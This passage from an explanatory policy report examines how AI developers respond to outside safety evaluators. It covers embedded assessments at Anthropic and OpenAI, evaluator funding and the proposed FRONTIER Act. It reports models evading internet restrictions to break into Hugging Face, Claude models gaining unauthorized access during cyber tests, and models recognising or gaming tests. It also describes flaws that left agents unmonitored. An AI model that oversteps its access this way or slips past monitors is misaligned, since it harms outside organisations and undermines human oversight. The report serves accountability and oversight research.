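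The study found adequate public responses to 25 of the 179 significant findings, but developers may have fixed others without saying so. To have fixed a majority, they would need to have quietly fixed at least 65 of the other 154, or 42 percent. If they had quietly fixed half of the 154, the true rate would be 57 percent and the public record would look the same, but 77 significant findings would remain unfixed.

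A company may have innocent reasons for not saying how it responded to a finding. Describing a repair could help attackers, although OpenAI's post shows that a company can often describe one safely once it is in place. The company may have retired the model before the report came out, or made one broad improvement that dealt with a dozen findings and mentioned none of them. Developers also had less than three months to respond to the newest findings before the study appeared. A less innocent reason is that a company's lawyers may prefer that it never admit a flaw.

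The count could also make developers look better than they were. An announced fix may not work, and the study's definition requires a company to document its fix but doesn't require an outsider to confirm it. Developers could also influence which findings reached the public. The nonprofit METR tested GPT-4 and Claude at an early stage under nondisclosure agreements that gave it no right to reveal its findings, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. Outside testers of GPT-5 could publish only after OpenAI had reviewed their work and possibly removed parts of it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

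The 86 percent figure therefore means that the public usually can't confirm that a developer acted on a serious outside finding. That is a failure of accountability, whatever the companies did internally, but it doesn't mean they left 86 percent of the hazards in place. The figure also can't show that mandatory fixes would have worked better, because only one finding led to binding action and there was no comparison group like the one in Gujarat.

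### When developers dispute a finding

Some findings need no fix because they are wrong or exaggerated. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, sending a question and grading the answer. A model working as an agent may do much better or worse depending on the tools and time it gets. Testers may also have advantages that criminals lack. During the biology tests, OpenAI let AISI read the reasoning of its monitoring software and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Some of the failures AISI found would have been much harder for an ordinary attacker to discover.

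A developer could reasonably rebut such a finding. But the study counts only mitigations as responses, so a company that published a convincing rebuttal would apparently still be among the 86 percent. The word "proportionate" allows for a small fix to a small problem, but not for concluding that nothing needed fixing.

On July 25, 2026, AISI began a routine test of models' hacking ability on simulated networks. On August 3 it told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another developer had sometimes gone beyond the scope of the test. OpenAI replied publicly and in some detail, with plans that included better monitoring, conditions for stopping a test and clearer escalation procedures. The reply is hard to classify because these measures make testing safer but do not necessarily change how a model behaves when it has a chance to exceed its instructions.

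Some outside findings may never reach an employee who can act on them. Software companies have long had channels for outsiders to report security flaws, and often pay for useful reports. Google alone paid $12 million in one year, according to *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a talk published by FAR.AI. The speaker said AI had no comparable system for other kinds of flaws and no legal protection for people who look for them, although OpenAI and Anthropic had started to offer rewards.

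Other developers publish so little that almost nothing can be inferred from their silence about a particular finding. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and September 2026. It could match only 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, to a published safety result, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results available by launch. The companies may have tested many more in private. Similarly, a count of their public responses to outside findings could miss responses they made in private.

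### A duty to reply

Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluation organizations with established oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. They concluded that formal mechanisms like those in these industries could make AI companies respond more consistently. The mechanisms they list cover access, response, fixing the problem, verification and follow-up. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues had written that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food.

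Bogen doesn't mention a duty to respond among her four complements. Such a duty need not require a company to fix anything. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, but it can't order them. By law, the Department of Transportation must answer the board's recommendations in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. A drug manufacturer with problems on its inspection record faces more pressure. It must reply within 15 business days if it wants the Food and Drug Administration to consider its answer before deciding whether to issue a warning letter, and the agency can impose further penalties if the problems continue.

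A similar rule for AI would have cleared up much of the uncertainty about the 154 findings. Each developer would have had to state in writing that it had fixed the problem, that it planned to, or that it disagreed, so outsiders could have distinguished quiet fixes from neglect. Such a rule would burden developers much less than mandatory repairs, but it would also put much less pressure on a developer willing to refuse publicly.

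*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) sets out how such a procedure could work for IVOs, the licensed private bodies that would check AI systems:

1. The developer and the government body that supervises the IVO both receive the full report, including its confidential parts.
2. If the evaluation also covers a company that uses the model in its own product, each company receives the findings about its own system but not the other's secrets.
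3. The developer has a defined opportunity to correct the problem or dispute the finding with reasons.
4. A panel of experts who took no part in the evaluation considers technical disputes. A reserve fund pays them.
5. The public gets a statement of what the evaluation covered, its overall result and its limitations.

The second step addresses the unclear responsibility in the invented hospital case, where the developer and the software company blamed each other. The fourth gives developers a fair way to challenge a bad test, which would make a duty to fix problems easier to defend. But a developer could also use a panel to delay, because it may have replaced the model by the time a three-month dispute ends.

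Industry bodies have been less willing to treat outside checks as an obligation. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, describes such checks in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) as a complement to internal assessments, for use "where appropriate". In practice, this leaves the developer to decide when to use them.

### Who tests the models and who pays

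Outside organizations do only a minority of the testing that developers report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Of the 519 evaluations, 68 percent were internal, which leaves about two per card that were not. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly in different developers' cards.

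A count of evaluations gives a short automated quiz the same weight as two months of expert attacks, so it doesn't show how the total effort was divided. Internal tests can be excellent, and a developer's own staff may find it easier to get a problem fixed. But a reader of a system card mostly depends on the company's account of its own product.

Some of the outside evaluators received money from developers they helped evaluate. Most of the other funding came from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was more concentrated than chance would explain. The mapping of these funding ties relied on what evaluators and funders disclose, so it may have missed some.

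An evaluator that hopes for another contract may choose a test the developer already expects, describe a failure in milder words or agree to leave it out of the public summary. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) defines evaluator capture by this dependence on revenue, although its simulations of the process gave mixed results. The mapping did not compare the conclusions of developer-funded evaluators with those of other evaluators, so it shows a conflict of interest but not its effect. The evidence from Gujarat's factories and from credit ratings is a good reason to take the conflict seriously.

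Rising costs make it harder to refuse the money. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a customer had asked for a harder version of a popular hacking test. It would require information about unpublished software flaws. One flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for them.

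Philanthropic money avoids the direct conflict, but if a few foundations support most independent evaluators, the foundations' interests help determine which risks get tested, and one foundation's change of plans could weaken several evaluators at once. Disclosure helps readers judge for themselves. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, promises in *Support us* to disclose industry sponsorship and says it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks.

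Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay evaluators through a common fund, much as a central fund paid the auditors in Gujarat. The essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* rejects the whole approach, arguing that evaluation organizations claim to be independent but are not, and that their work shifts the burden of proof from AI companies to outsiders, who must demonstrate a danger before anyone expects a developer to act. The 154 findings partly support this objection, because companies usually gave no public answer even when a hazard was documented. But users of ChatGPT Agent would have been worse off if CAISI had declined to test it.

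Even if a common fund paid evaluators, they would still depend on developers for access. Developers decide who sees an unreleased model, for how long and in how much detail, and they can cut off an evaluator after a harsh report, which would prevent it from writing another. "You have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios. Some testers reported that they had days to study a model where they once had weeks, and that limits on use prevented thorough tests. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which Casper co-wrote, likewise found that limited access, information and time can make evaluations less rigorous.

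## Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Testers can't see how a developer uses a model before release, no matter how much time they get with the finished version. AI companies increasingly use their most capable models internally to write code, run experiments and help train other models. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting embedded evaluators assess this work. The evaluators have already found faults that remote testers would probably have missed. But both companies admit evaluators voluntarily and can limit what the evaluators publish.

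### What a test of the finished model misses

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe dangers may arise inside a company long before the public can use a model, such as when a model tries to corrupt its successor. Risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model and how staff respond to an alarm. A model may recognize a test and behave better than it otherwise would.

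Suppose a developer has 1,000 copies of an unreleased model writing software, and a monitoring program reads their activity logs and flags anything suspicious. A remote tester can measure how often the model tries something forbidden in an artificial task, but can't find out whether the monitor reads all the logs, whether anyone looks at what it flags, or which passwords the copies have.

The developer could build a replica of its systems for remote testers, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that testers would have trouble confirming that the replica matched the real systems, which change constantly. The paper adds that working on site can be safer for the developer, because remote access may expose passwords and sensitive files to theft over the internet.

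### Three weeks at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the software that monitors the company's AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. One flaw could cause the software to mislabel some agents' activity and then fail to monitor it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

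Anthropic fixed another bug, which had left some agents' work unmonitored, less than 24 hours after METR identified it. OpenAI was also quick to fix the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, and both companies had every reason to act. METR's public report describes no formal procedure for cases where Anthropic refuses to fix a problem.

The next embedded assessment followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI models got around restrictions on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed the breach on July 21, according to the advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026). OpenAI temporarily slowed its model development and reported "great cost and delays to frontier research." A test shortly before public release would have come too late to prevent the breach.

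In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, worked at OpenAI to investigate the models' behavior. They had planned a two-day visit, but early drafts of their report left questions open, so OpenAI agreed to two more visits, and the work took six days in all. Being on site made it easier to ask how OpenAI had assembled its data and to request a fuller set of transcripts.

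The investigators still could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact any nonpublic information from the report, except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

Anthropic had similar incidents, and its contact with METR helped uncover one of them. On July 30 the company described three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in August staff were gathering transcripts to share with METR when they found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident,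 from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Anthropic's staff, not METR, found the fourth incident, and they found it because they were preparing material for an outsider to read. The Belfer Center's count of findings and public responses would not include this effect of outside review.

### The September pledges and the White House accord

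In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on every frontier AI company to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess models during and after training. Anthropic would grant this access whether or not its competitors did. It would give the evaluators desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic could redact material that was sensitive for security, legal or commercial reasons, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavorable.

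On September 12, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. One US regulator keeps examiners at the largest banks, and another stations at least two inspectors at every nuclear power plant. But both groups work for the government, and a bank cannot remove its examiners. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not a meaningful check because it had too few staff and was not independent enough, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees.

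METR could manage the social ties, for example by having colleagues who don't work at Anthropic review the findings, but it can't do anything about the evaluators' lack of authority. Only a law such as the FRONTIER Act could give them a right to stay.

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The team has six members, and Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company can still require them to redact some sensitive material. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and the biosecurity organization SecureBio. It was in early talks with Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models had broken into.

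Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also mentions the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies that signed it, Anthropic among them, promised to "partner with" auditors or evaluators from outside. As Anthropic describes it, this pledge is much weaker than what the two chief executives promised. A company could meet it by giving an evaluator a permanent office or by paying it for one week of product tests. The description mentions no minimum access, no right to publish and no duty to fix anything.

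### What METR concluded about Anthropic

Before its team began working inside Anthropic, METR had reviewed the company's written safety claims. Anthropic publishes risk reports assessing how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on AI that automates research and development. Anthropic had concluded that the risk was very low, partly because of a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

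METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based that judgment on evidence other than Anthropic's, including its own tests of the model. If it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and wrote a second review to cover those changes.

The next review, in October, covered a different danger, misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued, among other things, that its models were unlikely to be good at causing harm covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage from milder forms.

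Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but more because the models' abilities were limited than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That reassurance is temporary, since each new model is likely to be more capable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

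The reviewers relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. They had agreed to the work before the October announcement and did not have the access it promised, so they could judge Anthropic's account of its monitoring but could not test the monitoring. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

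Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. After hearing from the company, Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes, mostly to wording, and kept all their conclusions. They expected different terms in future.

Greater access came with heavier redaction. On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a "high-access" assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. METR reported that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely share its overall conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

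This protects the public from an evaluator that hides how little evidence it can show, but it doesn't replace that evidence. METR cautioned that much of the redacted material had more than one plausible interpretation, and outside scientists can't check METR's interpretation without seeing the material.

A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR could publish this disagreement but had no authority to decide whether the models had crossed the threshold.

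NPR reported that METR's assessment had raised concern about how close the leading companies were to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself, and that some people in the field were calling for new regulation. If that pressure leads to a law, the assessment will have influenced the company indirectly, through legislation.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

While METR was starting work at Anthropic, OpenAI was in a dispute over how its staff had dealt with outsiders. On October 9 it announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

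The three deny wrongdoing. Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI during the Hugging Face investigation, told the Associated Press that the company had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR. Korbak replied that the job was to talk to METR.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account of each case in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that the investigation was unprecedented and that the company was still developing its policies during it. By their account, Korbak had tried to follow the rules as they then stood. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable to human monitors, and had removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting, had asked the company to remove that access, and had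 accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking to the press.

The public accounts don't settle who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling what information leaves the company, since evaluators see material that competitors and criminals would value. But even if the dismissals were justified, they could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, because an engineer who isn't sure which conversations are allowed may avoid them all.

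Boeing's regulator missed a crucial test result because employees stayed silent about it, and embedded evaluators could miss information for the same reason. Charnock and colleagues note that staff may tell an on-site evaluator about concerns they have not raised with their managers, or may censor themselves while the evaluator is present.

Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a reason to stop working with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI did not stop working with METR over the firings.

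### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On November 16, OpenAI announced embedded assessments by METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models as they work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the assessments as a pilot. Apollo Research set out its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce set out its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

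| Assessor | What it will examine | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Versions of the model saved during that run, plus its training, test and monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
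| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models and selected tests | One report, with no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analyzing the inside of models | Staff embedded at OpenAI | Mainly findings for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behavior. METR may set its own priorities within the run it examines. It has also preliminarily agreed with OpenAI to test the company's monitoring again.

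Altman had promised ongoing, employee-like access. Four months and six weeks are not ongoing, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Transluce may ask for more access later, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves which Transluce employees take part, after checking for security problems and conflicts of interest.

Apollo's evaluators may talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. They can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

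The limit on what Transluce can publish creates the largest gap. The Hugging Face breach involved models that OpenAI was using internally, and such models are the main reason for sending evaluators inside. Transluce will have access to at least one of these models but can't publish any results about it. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. Not For Private Gain, which criticizes OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, says the committee supposedly has the power to stop a release. If so, a bad result could reach people able to act on it, but the public might never learn of it.

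Critics accused OpenAI of retreating. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that "nobody has access to internal Slack," the messaging service where employees discuss their work, and that only two of the assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

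Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was more favorable. He praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to act. But he agreed that the program fell short of Altman's promise, and observed that OpenAI had described it as meeting its commitments under the White House accord without mentioning that promise. He found the claim about the accord plausible, since a pledge merely to "partner" with evaluators is easy to meet.

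Mowshowitz also thought Goodfire's role looked more like contract work than independent assessment. He cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Transluce, by contrast, accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Its spokesperson told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, wrote that assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

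The critics are right about the wording of the promise, since one of OpenAI's partners confirms the difference. Transluce and OpenAI intend to begin a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, though they have not agreed on the details. It should then become clearer whether OpenAI has abandoned the promise or is moving toward it slowly.

### Who hears about a problem, and who must answer

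Charnock and colleagues offer a set of terms against which to judge these arrangements. They discuss seven questions that a developer and an evaluator should settle before work begins:

1. What will the evaluators examine? At a minimum, Charnock and colleagues recommend the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and the alignment of the models.
2. How will they gather information? They should test systems, question staff and read documents, so that they can compare one kind of evidence with another.
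3. How long will they stay? Continuous presence is best, because findings go out of date as models and safeguards change.
4. If they can't stay continuously, when will they visit? Regular visits should continue in the meantime, with extra ones after serious incidents or major changes.
5. What terms will protect them? They need guaranteed access, control over their own reports and protection from lawsuits for work within the agreed scope.
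6. What will they publish? They should issue a detailed report at least every three months and state whether redactions affect its conclusions.
7. Who will hear about a serious problem that the company doesn't fix?

The last question is the most relevant to Bogen's argument. To illustrate the four options that Charnock and colleagues describe, suppose evaluators discover that a developer's software fails to monitor one in ten of its agents' tasks. Fixing the software would delay a training run by a month.

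Without a formal procedure for reporting problems, the evaluators tell the team responsible for the software. The team may fix the problem immediately, as Anthropic did in March, or put it on a list for next year. The evaluators have nobody else to tell except the public, if their contract allows it.

The developer could instead require a senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, to review the findings and oversee the response. This takes the decision away from the team whose work is in question. But the officer may want to play down an embarrassing result, or may lack the influence to delay a training run that the chief executive wants to continue.

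A third option is for evaluators to bypass management and take the problem to an independent oversight body. At OpenAI this could be the Safety and Security Committee, and at Anthropic the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the public interest. The oversight body could order the delay if it had the authority and enough independence to use it. Somebody would also have to decide in advance how serious a problem must be, and how long it must remain unresolved, before evaluators may bypass management.

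The evaluators could also write to a government agency, with few redactions. An agency may be able to investigate or require a fix even if the whole company disagrees. But developers may stop inviting evaluators who can report them. Charnock and colleagues favor trying the internal routes first and turning to government only in exceptional cases. They doubt that developers will accept the government route while assessments remain voluntary.

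Transluce's agreement comes closest to the third option. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will also receive Transluce's full findings, so it doesn't depend on management to pass them on.

Charnock and colleagues also want every developer to publish a response to its evaluators. The response would list the recommendations the company intends to adopt, with a plan and timetable, and explain any rejections. The company would report its progress, and the evaluators' reports would list whatever remained undone. This goes further than the US Transportation Department's duty to answer crash investigators in writing, because evaluators who are still inside the company can check whether a fix works. Transluce's published terms do not require OpenAI to respond in this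 way.

A developer that volunteers for this takes risks that a more secretive competitor avoids. Evaluators may find something embarrassing, and a court could later order them to hand over their records. Charnock and colleagues suggest that an exit clause, which lets a developer block publication, could persuade more companies to take part. But they recognize that such a clause would let a company hide the findings the public most needs, and recommend guarantees that developers can't block publication.

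### How much confidence an assessment deserves

Two evaluators can both report that they found no serious problem when one read a company document and the other spent a year testing the company's systems. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell such results apart:

| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly judges a particular system | Best current practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
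| AAL-2 | Sees more nonpublic information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and examines a wider range of systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels measure how strong the evidence is, not how safe the company is. A developer could do badly in an AAL-2 audit while a competitor with the same fault does well in an AAL-1 audit that missed it.

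METR's October review would rank near the bottom of this scale, because the reviewers worked only from a document that Anthropic had written. PwC's assessment of Facebook's privacy program had the same weakness, because PwC judged the program against management's own description. METR's later work at Anthropic has several features of AAL-2. The OpenAI pilots are harder to place, because the assessors see a good deal of nonpublic material, but only in narrow areas agreed on with the company. None of these arrangements could rule out a determined effort to deceive the evaluators.

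Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire automatically once the assumptions behind them stop being true. METR's November review assessed models from July 15, almost four months earlier, so its conclusion of low risk does not cover any newer models.

### Whether there is anything to verify yet

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face breach, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science of how humans might lose control of AI is too young for evaluators to verify anything. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and a model may do well on a test because its training taught it to game such tests. The companies' public claims are also too vague and incomplete for an auditor to prove or disprove. Cotra's objection is a more basic form of Bogen's complaint that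 measurement standards are missing.

Cotra wants evaluators to investigate like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy methods that work, and scientists without a financial interest in AI could help write the standards. Readers could also tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one, which they can't do if both only announce that the risk is low.

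The objection is stronger for broad questions, such as whether a model is misaligned, than for narrow ones. An evaluator can check whether monitoring software covers all of a company's agents without a theory of machine motives, and METR's discovery in March led to a repair within a day. Auditors could start with such claims while scientists work on the harder ones.

Cotra's remedy also depends on the companies' consent. METR's November assessment was the sort of open-ended investigation Cotra recommends, yet Anthropic withheld most of the best evidence. Brundage and colleagues expect this problem to last, because many details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They conclude that transparency alone can't create justified trust, and that the public will sometimes have to rely on an auditor who has seen information the public can't see.

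A second objection is that having evaluators on site proves nothing by itself. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the access companies have promised produces useful results. The OpenAI investigation illustrates the problem, because METR and Redwood Research were in the company's offices but could not query the model whose behavior they were investigating. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, likewise said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

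Companies can also cite the evaluators' presence as a sign of approval, just as they can cite a certificate from an easy test. OpenAI announced its program before Transluce had even started work.

But without access, evaluators would have missed some of the evidence. A remote tester would have been unlikely to find the monitoring flaw at Anthropic, and readers of the company's public risk report could not have known that the internal version contained more worrying examples. Disclosure can solve part of the problem. Transluce has promised to publish what it asked to see, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how this affected its conclusions, so readers can judge how useful its access was.

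## The FRONTIER Act and the proposed industry standards body

Anthropic and OpenAI give evaluators access voluntarily and can narrow or end it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would give outside assessors a legal right to examine the largest developers. Those developers would have to respond to the assessors' recommendations in writing within two weeks. But the bill doesn't expressly require them to fix a problem or hold back a model, so it would only partly meet Bogen's demand for mandatory fixes.

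Three Republicans (Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin) and three Democrats (Lori Trahan, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam) sponsor the bill, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It was introduced in the House on July 23, 2026, as H.R. 9925.

### Which developers the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, each with all the duties of the tiers below it. The revenue and spending figures cover the previous three years and include a company's affiliates.

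| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; register with the Commerce Department; report regularly on risks from internal use |
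| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed IVO for ongoing assessment |

An operation is a single calculation, and 10²⁶ is 100 trillion trillion of them. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise these thresholds but not lower them. That reassures small companies, but if developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, the law would not cover those models until Congress amended it.

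The report on a new model must cover its intended uses, any restrictions, the results of the developer's tests for catastrophic risk, and the role of outsiders in those tests. A large developer must explain in its safety framework how it identifies dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and protects it from theft.

The bill covers only catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a model helping someone make or use a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaping human control. The definition would exclude a biased hiring tool, regardless of how many applicants it rejected.

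Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over one. If the incident threatened someone's life, they would have to alert law enforcement within 24 hours. The bill doesn't define loss of control, so it's unclear whether the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models would have counted.

### What the verifiers would do

In the yearly audit, an auditor checks whether a developer followed its own framework, while an IVO would judge whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. The IVO's work would also cover models that only the developer's own staff use.

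The Under Secretary would license IVOs. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its test methods, its staff's qualifications, and how it would prescribe fixes and check them. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license of an IVO that lost its independence, used obsolete methods or approved models that turned out to be inadequately protected.

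The developer would choose its own licensed IVO. The bill does not specify who pays the IVO, though the requirement to "retain" one suggests that the developer would. For the yearly audit, the bill forbids payments that depend on the result and bars either side from having a financial interest in the other. It sets no such limits on IVOs, leaving their conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's regulations. It also does not stop a developer from replacing an IVO after a harsh report.

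An IVO would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model is expected to bring $1 billion in benefits a year, and the IVO estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that the model will contribute to a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $10 million a year, so the model passes. If the true chance is 1 in 50, the expected loss is $2 billion a year and the model should fail. Two competent IVOs could easily disagree by that much, because nobody has a settled way to estimate such chances. The bill lets each IVO set out its own method in its plan, subject to minimum requirements that the Under Secretary would write.

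### Whether evaluators would work inside companies

The bill requires "ongoing assessment" and a report from the IVO at least every six months. It gives the IVO timely access, on request, to the people, systems and unredacted records it reasonably needs. Rubio-Licht, citing Politico, reported that the bill would require developers to embed outside evaluators in their development processes, but the text doesn't require this. An IVO could work at the company's offices, or it could visit occasionally and request documents between visits.

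In other respects, the bill would give IVOs stronger rights than embedded evaluators have now. Apollo Research's evaluators at OpenAI may speak freely only with employees the company has approved. Under the bill, a developer could impose security and confidentiality rules only if they were narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and business information. The IVO would have to describe any serious limits on its access in its report. A developer that refused reasonable access could be fined up to $1 million a day.

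### A failed assessment, step by step

Suppose a very large developer plans to release a model on March 20. In the invented hospital test, its IVO gets working attack code 12 percent of the time. The IVO concludes that the safeguards are inadequate and recommends a stronger filter and a new test before release. The bill would then set this timetable:

1. On March 1, the IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
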